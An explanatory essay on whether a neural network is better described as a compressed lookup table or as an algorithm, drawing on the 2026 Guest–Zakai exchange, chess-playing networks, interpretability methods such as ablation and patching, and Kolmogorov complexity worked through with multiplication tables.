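# Lookup tables, algorithms and compression as descriptions of what a neural network knows

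## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program gives good answers to a collection of examples. The trained network answers without consulting the examples, so the numbers must hold some information about them. People describe the network either as a compressed store of its training data or as a set of procedures for working out answers. Some writers hold that the two descriptions are equivalent, but that claim is hard to judge without knowing what "equivalent" means.

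A small version of the problem arises in school arithmetic. Pupils in England's state schools take a times-table test at the age of eight or nine. It has 25 questions, drawn from the 121 products between 2 × 2 and 12 × 12, and allows six seconds for each. Suppose that Anna and Ben both get full marks. Anna has memorised the table and recalls directly that 7 × 8 is 56. Ben never memorised it, but he adds very fast and reaches 56 by counting 8, 16, 24 and so on. Do they know the same thing?

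The test cannot settle that. The validity framework for the Standards and Testing Agency's *Multiplication tables check* states that a timed test of recall is not a suitable way to assess pupils' strategies, and leaves that assessment to teachers. It also reports that a trial with over 1,000 children pointed to six seconds as the limit that best discourages working out while leaving time to recall and type. Most real children use a mixture of Anna's and Ben's methods. In the training study *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children*, pupils used recall about 19 per cent of the time before a course of multiplication practice and 38 per cent of the time after it, when they still worked out 60 per cent of the answers.

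Anna has a lookup table, a list that stores the answer for each input separately, so no entry helps to produce another. If she forgets 7 × 8, she still knows 7 × 9. Ben has an algorithm, a finite procedure that produces the answers for many inputs by reusing the same steps, so a mistake in how he carries tens would make dozens of his products wrong. A third pupil might rely on heuristics, partial rules that cover some inputs and only raise the odds of the right answer, such as "multiples of five end in 0 or 5".

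Anna and Ben agree on every question in the test. If 13 × 14 is added, Ben calculates 182, but Anna has no entry for it in her table. A comparison of two descriptions therefore needs a domain, the set of inputs over which it is supposed to hold.

The word "know" also needs clarifying. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) distinguish competence, which depends on what someone succeeds in doing, from understanding, which depends on how the mind is organised. Anna and Ben have equal competence on the test. Knowledge can also be tacit, meaning that it shapes what a speaker or system does even though the speaker or system cannot state it. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives an example in *What is Cognitive Science?* A listener who is told that John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it takes "he" to be John. If the sentence ends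 "because he wanted to read it", the listener takes "he" to be Fred. Listeners draw on what they know about books and giving to work this out, but they don't notice any reasoning.

### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are called activations.

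Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right one, calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times with further examples. No one specifies how the network should get from input to output. The network could end up like Anna or like Ben, and it could score highly on the training examples in either case.

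Researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on them afterwards. Correct answers on these held-out inputs count as generalisation. A network memorises when it stores training examples one by one, so that its success does not carry over to unseen inputs. The statistician Peter Grünwald illustrates the difference with curves in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 or lower can pass exactly through any *n* points on a graph, provided no two are one above the other. But a high-degree curve fitted this way typically misses a second set of points from the same source by a wide margin. Success on held-out inputs rules out a mere list of the training examples, but it does not identify the procedure the network uses, because a set of good heuristics can also do well on new cases.

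A language model is a network that learns from text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next one. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It answers 7 × 8 in the same way as any other question, and this sometimes affects accuracy. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Someone who really counted would find the two about equally hard. The paper attributes the difference to 30 being more common in ordinary text.

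### Compression and description length

People who see a network as a store usually add that the store is compressed. Compression means describing data in fewer bits than it takes to list it. It is lossless if the data can be restored exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if not, as with most photographs on a phone.

To measure it, one adds two quantities:

L(M) + L(D|M)

The description length of data D using a model M is L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data once the model is given. Grünwald's tutorial presents the rule of choosing the model with the smallest description length. The reason it gives is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data.

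Listing a string of 3,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet takes 6,000 bits, at two bits a letter. If the string is ABC repeated 1,000 times, the instruction "repeat ABC 1,000 times" describes it with 6 bits for the block, 10 for the number and, say, 100 for the command to repeat. L(M) is then 116 bits, and L(D|M) is zero because nothing remains to be stated. If someone then changes five letters at random, the rule still gets 2,995 right, and a list of corrections can follow it. Each correction takes 12 bits for the position and 2 for the letter, so five take 70 bits, plus a few to state how many there are. The total stays under 200 bits, and the compression is lossless. Without the corrections, the description takes only 116 bits, but the compression is lossy because the string it produces has five wrong letters.

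Grünwald explains that a string of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed this way, because the shortest program that prints it is little more than the string itself and an instruction to print it.

The first term is awkward to measure for a neural network, because its parameters are numbers with many decimal places and must be rounded to be stated in bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. Grünwald worries more generally that the same model can have a long description in one code and a short one in another. A network's description length therefore depends on the coding scheme. It is also only a count of bits, so it doesn't specify the steps a system goes through when it uses them.

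### Three levels and three meanings of "equivalent"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe any system that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical hardware that carries out the procedure. Anna and Ben solve the same problem with the same kind of brain, but they use different procedures. If Ben wrote his procedure as a program and ran it on a laptop, the same procedure would run on different hardware.

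People know a good deal about a network's top level, because they chose the training objective. They also know the bottom level, at least where a company lets outsiders see the weights. Training produced the procedure in the middle, and nobody wrote it down. This middle level is the one in dispute, and it was the crux of a 2026 exchange over whether a network is a kind of database. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the lower two levels. A device can also combine lookup and computation at the middle level. Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might be especially fast at the logarithm of 1, and one possible reason is that it stores that answer and computes the rest.

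"Equivalent" can mean three things. In the first sense, two descriptions have the *same answers* if they give the same output for every input in a domain, as Anna and Ben do for the 121 products.

Two descriptions have the *same information* if each can be recovered from the other, which Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* calls informational equivalence. Running Ben's procedure 121 times and writing down the results produces Anna's table. But her table does not determine which method Ben uses, because it fits a pupil who adds seven eights, a pupil who adds eight sevens, and a pupil whose method breaks down above 12. Simon's own example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to flip as one looks at it. Anyone who has settled which face is in front can reproduce the drawing, but the drawing does not determine which face that is. If Ben were described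 only by his 121 answers, each description could be recovered from the other, but "same information" would then mean only "same answers".

They have the *same working* if their internal steps are the same, and Anna's and Ben's plainly differ. Simon had a related but looser notion, calling two representations computationally equivalent if they yield the same information for about the same amount of computation. For example, a rectangle might have one line that cuts it into two squares and another that runs along a diagonal. A person could find out whether the lines cross by proving it from axioms, solving a pair of equations or glancing at a sketch. The three representations hold the same information but require very different amounts of computation. Even equal amounts would not establish the same working, since two quite different procedures can take equally long.

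### Evidence about inner steps

Psychologists cannot directly observe how a pupil gets an answer, so they look for indirect signs. Ben should slow down as the number of additions grows, and Anna should not. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters and then judged whether another letter was among them. Each extra letter in the set added the same delay, whether or not the tested letter was in it, as if people searched the whole list every time. So recall has steps too, but something is a lookup table if its steps only find the answer and do not build it out of other answers.

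Timing is less useful with a language model, which does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. But researchers who have the weights can read and change every activation. Reading alone gives only correlations, because a pattern may accompany an answer without helping to produce it, so researchers test for causes by changing the activations.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what that part does. An ideal Anna and an ideal Ben would respond to it very differently. Removing one entry from a table loses one answer, while removing a step from a shared procedure causes wrong answers across the whole domain, including on inputs that were not in the training data. A test that collects answers from the undamaged system cannot detect this difference. Brain injury has produced rough human counterparts. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature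 of arithmetical cognition*, reviews many of them, including a patient who was very bad at recalling number facts but excellent at deriving answers from facts already known. Another patient could no longer judge approximate quantities but could still do some exact sums by rote.

Disruption does not always separate recall from calculation so clearly. Fresnoza, Christova and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, used magnetic pulses to disturb small areas of the brain in 16 volunteers, who reported for each problem whether they had recalled or calculated the answer. The researchers expected that disturbing the left angular gyrus would harm only the recall of products, but it harmed calculated products too. The same difficulty arises in neural networks. Separately stored items can share weights, so damage that spreads from one item to others does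 not by itself prove that the network uses a common procedure for them.

Patching, which is more selective, replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. For example, a researcher runs the network on 7 × 8 and records the activations, then runs it on 7 × 6 and substitutes one part's recorded activity mid-run. If the output moves from 42 to 56, that part carried enough information about the second number to change the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that patching activity from an intact run into a corrupted one helps test whether a part is sufficient for the behaviour, while the reverse swap helps test whether it is necessary. Researchers repeat these tests on different parts to try to isolate a circuit, the part of a network mostly responsible for performing one task.

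These methods can mislead. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), setting part of a network to zero or filling it with noise can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, so the resulting damage reflects the intervention as much as the part's role. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing how they corrupted the input or scored the effect could change which parts of the same model appeared important.

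## The 2026 dispute over whether a neural network is a database

Scientists and company founders often say that nobody understands how neural networks work. In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, three researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, rejected that claim in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They call it a form of mysterianism, the idea that human minds cannot be understood, and object to applying that idea to machines that people designed. They argue that engineers know a network's mechanism because they built it, and also know what the network is for and which mathematical function it is meant to approximate.

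Engineers often cannot predict what a network will do, but Guest and colleagues do not count this as a failure to understand it. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, soon swings in ways that nobody can forecast, yet physicists know its equations and understand it. They also argue that thousands of units are no more mysterious than one. Each unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They hold that the real change is in the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in 2018 and nearly everything on the internet in 2025.

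The preprint treats only the data that the model holds, in stored or compressed form, as unknown. It compares a network to a digitised library, whose readers care about the documents and have no reason to study the paper they were printed on or the query language (the notation for requests such as "find every document containing the word apple"). It concludes that databases and networks "exclusively house data".

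The comparison between a neural network and a database is stronger than it may look. The code that multiplies inputs by weights can be the same whether a network has learned chess or French, just as one database program can hold medical records or train times. Training changes only the weights, which are a file of numbers. Engineers know the program, so whatever they don't know about the network is in that file.

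But a file can also contain a program. If a company kept a chess engine's source code in a database, someone could understand the database software perfectly and still not know how the engine chooses a move. The weights are data, but they could be data in the way that records are or in the way that instructions are.

Building the training process does not tell engineers which description of the network is correct. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, grants that engineers understand the training recipe but not the particular solution it produces. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even the designers, who can observe every step of training, may not understand how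 the network learned.

### Zakai's reply

The computer scientist Alon Zakai, who posts as azakai, answered the preprint in June 2026 with *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. Zakai agrees that engineers know the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, but argues that they don't know the middle one, the procedure.

To explain why the procedure matters, Zakai imagines betting money on a game against a conventional chess program. If the program looks only three moves ahead, a player can set a trap that takes four. If it only recalls memorised positions, the player can make a few odd moves to reach a position it has not stored. The player would not arrive at either plan just from knowing that the program plays chess and having the computer it runs on within reach.

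Zakai then argues that the database view leads back to the question of which algorithm the network uses. A network that learns from a very large body of data cannot store all of it, so it must compress the data. There are many ways to do this, and each is an algorithm, so anyone who wants to know what the network holds must find out which one it uses. Zakai concludes that the two views are equivalent, though they seem at odds.

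### Can a network memorise chess?

The claim that the data will not fit has good support in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took ten million games from the website Lichess. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without searching through continuations.

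The largest network had about 270 million parameters, or one for every 57 estimates. The researchers sorted the estimates into 128 grades, so a plain list needs 7 bits for each, or about 13 gigabytes in total, not counting the space needed to record which position each estimate belongs to. The parameters take up about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits each. The list could be compressed because some grades are more common than others, so the sizes alone do not prove much.

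Performance on new positions is better evidence. The network completely solved 95.4 per cent of the 10,000 test puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which began from a position in the training data. It also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The result depends on the amount of training data. When trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more started to overfit, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

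Ruoss and colleagues take their result to suggest that the network contains an approximate version of Stockfish's method. But they measured how closely the network's answers match Stockfish's more than how similar the two methods are. Stockfish gets its estimates by searching, whereas the network makes a single pass through 16 layers for each move and may rely on heuristics.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) later trained a network of the same size after removing all positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens. On boards with these extra pieces, the network still made legal moves 97 per cent of the time, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent on ordinary boards. On artificial boards with up to 15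 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 14 per cent were among Stockfish's ten best. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its ability to choose good ones.

Specialised networks still play chess better than general-purpose language models. The BT4 network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that general-purpose models played decently in positions similar to those they had probably seen in training, but that their play was brittle elsewhere.

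### From compression to algorithms

A network without room for all its data could still be a lookup table. It might keep a tenth of its examples exactly and drop the rest, which would make it a lossy store. The puzzle results rule this out for the chess network, but in general a network described as "compressed" could still work this way.

It is also unclear which algorithm Zakai means. A zip file uses one algorithm to compress data and another to restore it. Both are public and the same for every file, so only the contents can be unknown. Guest and colleagues could likewise say that training a network compresses data and multiplying by the weights restores it.

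Zakai answers that nobody chose the network's format in advance and that the data does not dictate one. This matters because M, the general method in the description length L(M) + L(D|M), determines how the network treats new inputs. A zip file's method is fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas a network's has to be found in training. Someone can know how training adjusts weights without knowing which regularities it found. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly accepts the label of compression, classing language models as systems of "representational compression", but still argues that they need a theory at Marr's middle level.

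A message to the Italian mailing list Nexa in May 2026 raised a different objection to the preprint, that a database finds one record among billions almost instantly, while even a small language model needs thousands of matrix multiplications to produce an answer. This difference is real, and the amount of computation required was part of what Simon meant by computational equivalence. But it doesn't settle whether the network is a store, since a heavily compressed archive also takes a lot of computation to read.

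### The same data, different networks

Zakai points out that the same data can produce different networks. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the same games, which solved 88.9, 94.5 and 95.4 per cent of the puzzles. Even networks that give the same answers can differ internally.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to report whether a string of six binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all of them got every string right. The researchers used patching to find the smallest group of units that carried the running answer. They counted a group as sufficient if swapping its activity changed the output as expected more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

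They ran a similar test on five language models that had the same design, training recipe and training text, and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. With a threshold of 95 per cent, some models needed two attention heads and others needed three. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. Different counts do not prove that the procedures differ, because one network may use three units to do what another does with two. But they do mean that the training data and the right answers do not fully determine a network's inner workings.

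This makes the equivalence hard to defend if "data" means the training set. The network and the training set do not contain the same information. Deriving the network from the training set would also require knowing the network's size, its starting weights and the details of training, and nobody could recover the whole training set from a network that compresses it lossily.

If "data" instead means whatever the weights hold, the data view and the algorithm view trivially contain the same information, because they describe the same file of numbers. Calling the network a database still doesn't explain the steps by which it uses those numbers.

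Zakai's argument shows that a person who calls the network a database still has to ask how it works. This is enough to counter the preprint's claim that only the data is unknown, though it does not establish an equivalence.

### Two chess examples

Zakai gives an example that seems to fit both descriptions equally well. In it, a network evaluates a chess position only by adding up the pieces, with 3 points for a knight, 5 for a rook and so on. With the customary values for the other pieces, each player starts with 39 points. If we ignore pawn promotion, White's lead is always one of the 79 whole numbers from −39 to 39.

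This network can be described as an algorithm that counts each side's pieces, multiplies the counts by the pieces' values and subtracts one total from the other. It can also be described as a lossy compressor, because it sorts all positions into 79 groups and discards all other information, including whether a king is about to be mated. The two descriptions give the same answer for every position, since the groups cover new positions as well as old ones.

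They still specify different things, because the groups do not determine how the network assigns a position to one of them. It might add up the pieces one at a time, or it might store a total for every possible combination of pieces. A player can have up to eight pawns, two each of knights, bishops and rooks, and one queen, which makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 combinations. For two players that is 486 × 486, or 236,196 entries, which would fit easily in a modern network. Ablation could distinguish the two designs, as it could distinguish Anna from Ben. Changing the value of a knight in the first would affect the score on every board where the players have unequal numbers of knights, while deleting one entry from the second would affect only one combination.

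The other example is a database of chess positions, each with a record of who went on to win. Its developer secretly adds a feature for positions that are not in the database. For these positions, the program tries every move and every reply, about 900 sequences if each player has 30 legal moves. If they all lead to a win for the same player, either in the records or by checkmate, the program reports that win. Otherwise it reports a draw. The user sees only the result and cannot tell whether it came from a record or the search.

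Taken literally, this rule has a flaw that reading the records would not reveal. If White can checkmate immediately but also has some pointless moves, not every sequence leads to a White win, so the program reports a draw. The developer could also change many of the program's answers by making it search three moves ahead, without changing any record.

The example is a good reason to look beyond the contents of a database. It also counts against Zakai's claim, because two programs with identical records can follow different procedures. The comparison with a network is imperfect. An engineer could remove the search code from this program and see which answers it still gives, but a network's equivalent of search code, if it has one, is not in a separate file.

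Sometimes, though, the data does explain a weakness. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained occasionally made aimless moves in winning positions and even failed to win. The researchers traced this to their labels without needing to examine the inside of the network. They had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five had the same score.

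### What a network could compute and what it does compute

Guest and colleagues also write that networks "can only but provide correlations". Zakai replies with two mathematical results. Large enough networks are universal approximators, which means they can match any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as one likes. They are also Turing complete, which means they can carry out any procedure a computer can, given enough time and memory.

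These results answer the argument that a thousand units are no more mysterious than one, because understanding one unit does not tell us what a group of them does. Suppose a unit switches on when the weighted sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold makes it switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold could not be below zero, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are 0. The two weights together would then also exceed the threshold, so the unit would wrongly switch on when both inputs are 1. Three units can do it together. One detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the third switches on when the first is on and the second is off.

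Zakai states that a neural network is Turing complete only if it is large enough and runs in a loop. A language model takes a fixed number of steps for each token, so in a single pass it can carry out an algorithm only on problems up to a certain size. Models that write out intermediate steps and read them back get around this limit.

The larger problem is that these results concern possible networks. The piece counter's architecture could be capable of a deep search even if the network only counts pieces. Zakai accepts that it is an open question whether training explores the full range of algorithms, but elsewhere argues that "language models only do statistics" and "language models can implement any algorithm" cannot both be true. Both can be true if the first describes what trained models do and the second describes what their design allows. Universality also does not distinguish tables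 from algorithms, since a large enough lookup table can match any function on a finite domain.

Training may tend to find a much narrower range of solutions than a network could represent. Mészáros and colleagues discuss a conjecture that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn a procedure that works on inputs longer than those in training when that procedure can be written as a short program using the transformer's basic operations. Researchers have also found that some language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. The only way to find out what a particular network has learned is to examine it.

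*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied Leela's network without the search program that normally accompanies it. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's activations, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Interventions on the network also showed that activity on the square where that later move would land had an unusually large effect on the output. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. Zakai's question of whether a network calculates two moves ahead or four may therefore not have a single answer.

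Even a correct account of the look-ahead would not always predict Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. Although the look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, the late layers shifted the choice towards safer play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles. Adjusting the activations to counter the preference for safety let the network solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. An opponent would do better to steer for positions where Leela's winning move is a sacrifice than to set a trap one move beyond its usual depth.

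## The multiplication table and the program that multiplies

Nobody can yet write out everything that Leela's network does with a chess position. A table and a program are easier to compare for multiplication, because we can write both out in full and count their bits.

A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 has 100 entries. None is above 100, so each fits in 7 bits and the whole table takes 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text. Since 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 have the same answer, as do all such pairs, it is enough to store 55 of the products, which takes 385 bits.

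For Ben we need a real program. The 6502, a processor in many home computers of the 1980s, can add but has no instruction for multiplying, so programmers had to write their own routines. NESdev's *8-bit Multiply* gives one that takes up 46 bytes, or 368 bits. It repeatedly halves one number, ignoring remainders, and doubles the other. Whenever the first number is odd, it adds the second to a running total. For 13 × 11, the 11 becomes 5, 2 and 1 while the 13 becomes 26, 52 and 104. Since 11, 5 and 1 are odd, the answer is 13 + 26 + 104 = 143.

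For the school table, the program takes 368 bits and the list takes 385, so the program saves only 17 bits. For a 5 × 5 table, the list is shorter than the program, because 25 products of 5 bits each take only 125 bits. The comparison is also rough at this size, because it leaves out the few instructions needed to find an entry in the list and the processor's ability to add, which the program relies on. In a language with a multiplication sign, the program shrinks to three characters.

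None of this matters for larger numbers. A multiplication table for numbers with up to *n* digits has 10²ⁿ entries, each with up to 2*n* digits at about 3.3 bits a digit.

| Numbers up to | Entries | Bits per entry, at most | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 6.6 | 83 bytes |
| 99 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 17 kilobytes |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 26.6 | 330 megabytes |
| 9,999,999,999 | 10²⁰ | 66.4 | 830 billion gigabytes |

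The 46-byte routine only multiplies numbers up to 255. There are 65,536 pairs of such numbers, and a table of their products, at two bytes each, would take up twice as much memory as a 6502 can address. A version for longer numbers needs extra instructions to pass carries from one byte to the next. That same program can then multiply ten-digit or thousand-digit numbers, as long as there is memory for the numbers.

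### Chiang's file of sums

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang based a thought experiment on this difference in a *New Yorker* essay of February 2023, and Zakai quotes the thought experiment in full. Chiang describes a text file with a million examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any compression program could shrink the file, but he thinks the best way would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator could reproduce the million examples and also solve problems that were never in the file. Chiang uses this to explain why good compression might require understanding.

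The calculator would roughly halve the size of the compressed file. Suppose that every line multiplies two random numbers below 10,000, such as 4821 × 3097 = 14930637. As plain text, each line takes 19 characters, and the file takes about 19 megabytes. Because the file consists mostly of digits, an ordinary compressor can store each one in 3.3 bits instead of 8. The two factors then take 26.6 bits and the answer about the same, which reduces the file to 6.6 megabytes. The calculator adds a few hundred bits but makes the answers unnecessary, leaving 3.3 megabytes.

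Even a perfect calculator would only halve this file, because it can produce the answers but not the questions. Someone chose the questions at random, so no rule predicts them, and anyone who wants the file back in its original order has to store them.

A file a hundred times as long could shrink far more if it listed all 100 million products from 0 × 0 to 9999 × 9999 in order. The questions would then follow a rule, as the answers do, and a few hundred bits would be enough to encode the whole file.

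Chiang's essay compares ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a photograph saved with some loss of detail. In a passage reproduced in *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, he uses lossy compression to explain why models gave nonsensical answers to factual questions. He concluded that the language models of the time did not show true understanding, though Zakai adds that Chiang kept an open mind.

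Language models' arithmetic from that period supports part of this verdict. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that after seeing some worked examples, the model got every two-digit addition right, but only 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit ones. A calculator program does not fail like this, but GPT-3 was not simply recalling answers from a table either. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions they had tested and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, and took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed sums set out in columns, but that is unlikely to explain 80 per cent accuracy. A set of partial rules would fit these results better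 than either a table or a calculator.

Chiang also proposed a practical test, based on how a JPEG gets worse when it is saved repeatedly: if a company would not train its next model on the current model's text, users should be wary of that text too. He predicted that OpenAI would try to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. Zakai points out that companies have since deliberately trained models on selected AI-generated material. By Chiang's test, this counts in favour of the newer models.

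### Kolmogorov complexity

Chiang's "greatest compression ratio" has a mathematical counterpart. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. The following two lines of Python print the complete table for numbers up to 9,999:

```
for a in range(10000):
 for b in range(10000):print(a*b)
```

A program that prints the multiplication table for numbers of up to four digits can be written in 56 characters, or 448 bits, whereas the list it prints takes about 2.7 billion bits. Extending the table to ten-digit numbers adds twelve zeros to the program, or 96 bits, and makes the list more than two trillion times as long.

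The length of the shortest program that produces a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the string. This fixed amount can be much larger than a table of 700 bits, but it is negligible for a table of billions of bits.

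Most strings, like most records of coin tosses, have no program much shorter than a "print program", the physicist Charles Bennett's term in *Complexity in the Universe* for a program that simply contains the string. There are too few short programs for every string to have one, and fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. For *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), researchers trained a small network on binary addition and then, as a control, on the same 16,384 questions with random eight-digit answers. A short program can produce the correct sums, but the random answers take 131,072 bits to list and almost certainly have no program much shorter than that, so the network can learn them only by memorising them.

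By this measure, the multiplication table and the program that prints it carry nearly the same information. Running the program gives the table, and someone who has only the table lacks at most the program's 448 bits, which is very few compared with 2.7 billion. But those bits specify the method, which this table doesn't determine, just as Anna's didn't.

There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. One could try all programs in order of length, but some run forever, and no test can always distinguish these from the ones that are merely slow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that in any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. Finding a short program that outputs a network's weights, or any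 other file, would therefore prove that the file is simple, but failing to find one would not prove that it is complex.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, uses the same theory to suggest comparing ChatGPT to orange juice concentrate instead. The manufacturer removes the water, and the customer later adds different water. A JPEG is meant to restore one particular picture, but ChatGPT does not need to restore a particular Wikipedia article, only to produce one that explains the topic well. Formally, a short program *p* describes a set of *m* possible texts, the real text *x* is a random member of that set, and |*p*| + log *m* is close to K(*x*).

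The program describes every file of a million correct multiplications, and the 26.6 million bits of random questions specify which of them is Chiang's. A system that had only the program could write a new file that was just as correct, but it could not reproduce Chiang's. That counts as a loss only if the user wanted that particular file rather than arithmetic.

### Trading time for storage

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes a passage in which Bennett illustrates what this leaves out with an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it "saves its owner the effort of recalculating these positions".

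Engineers make this trade deliberately. *The Return of Table-Based Computing* (Parhami, 2018) describes the printed tables that people used before pocket calculators. A table with 900 logarithms covers the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01. To find the logarithm of 35.419, a reader would look up 3.54, correct for the remaining 0.0019 and add 1 for the factor of ten.

The same approach works for multiplication, because a product can be built from two squares:

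ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

The product of two numbers is the square of their sum minus the square of their difference, divided by 4, so 7 × 8 = (225 − 1) / 4 = 56. For four-digit numbers, a list of squares needs about 20,000 entries and about 70 kilobytes, compared with 330 megabytes for a list of products. But each answer then requires two lookups, three additions or subtractions, and a division by 4, which is trivial in binary.

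Parhami explains that a table grows exponentially with the number of digits in its inputs, while the circuits that calculate the same function grow much more slowly. He compares the two for whole-number square roots, counting each stored bit as one logic gate. For 8-bit inputs, the table takes about 1,000 gates and the circuits take 12,000 to 18,000. For 12-bit inputs, the table takes 25,000 and the circuits 26,000 to 37,000. For 16-bit inputs, the table takes 524,000, around ten times as many as the circuits. The circuit figures are estimates, and Parhami warns that the input size at which the circuits become smaller than the table depends heavily on the technology. Cheaper memory favours larger tables.

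No single multiplication routine is best, even for the old 6502 processor. *6502 Integer Multiplication* compares more than 120 routines and finds that each trades speed against memory. NESdev's 46-byte routine takes from 17 to 403 cycles, depending on the numbers being multiplied.

### Measures that count time

Several measures of information try to include this cost. The computer scientist Leonid Levin added the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the definition:

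Kt(*w*) = the smallest value of |*e*| + log *t*, where program *e* prints *w* in *t* steps

Doubling the running time adds only one bit to Levin's measure. If the Python program took 1,000 steps for each of its 100 million products, its score would rise from 448 to about 485 bits. The table is therefore simple by this measure too.

Another measure, KT, counts every step as one bit, and requires the program to answer a question about any single position in the table instead of printing the whole table. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines KT as the smallest possible sum of the description's length and the time for one such answer. For a complete list, the sum is the list's length plus the time for a quick lookup, while for a program it is the program's length plus the time for one calculation. The list can have the smaller sum only if a single calculation takes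 more steps than the list has bits, and multiplication takes far fewer.

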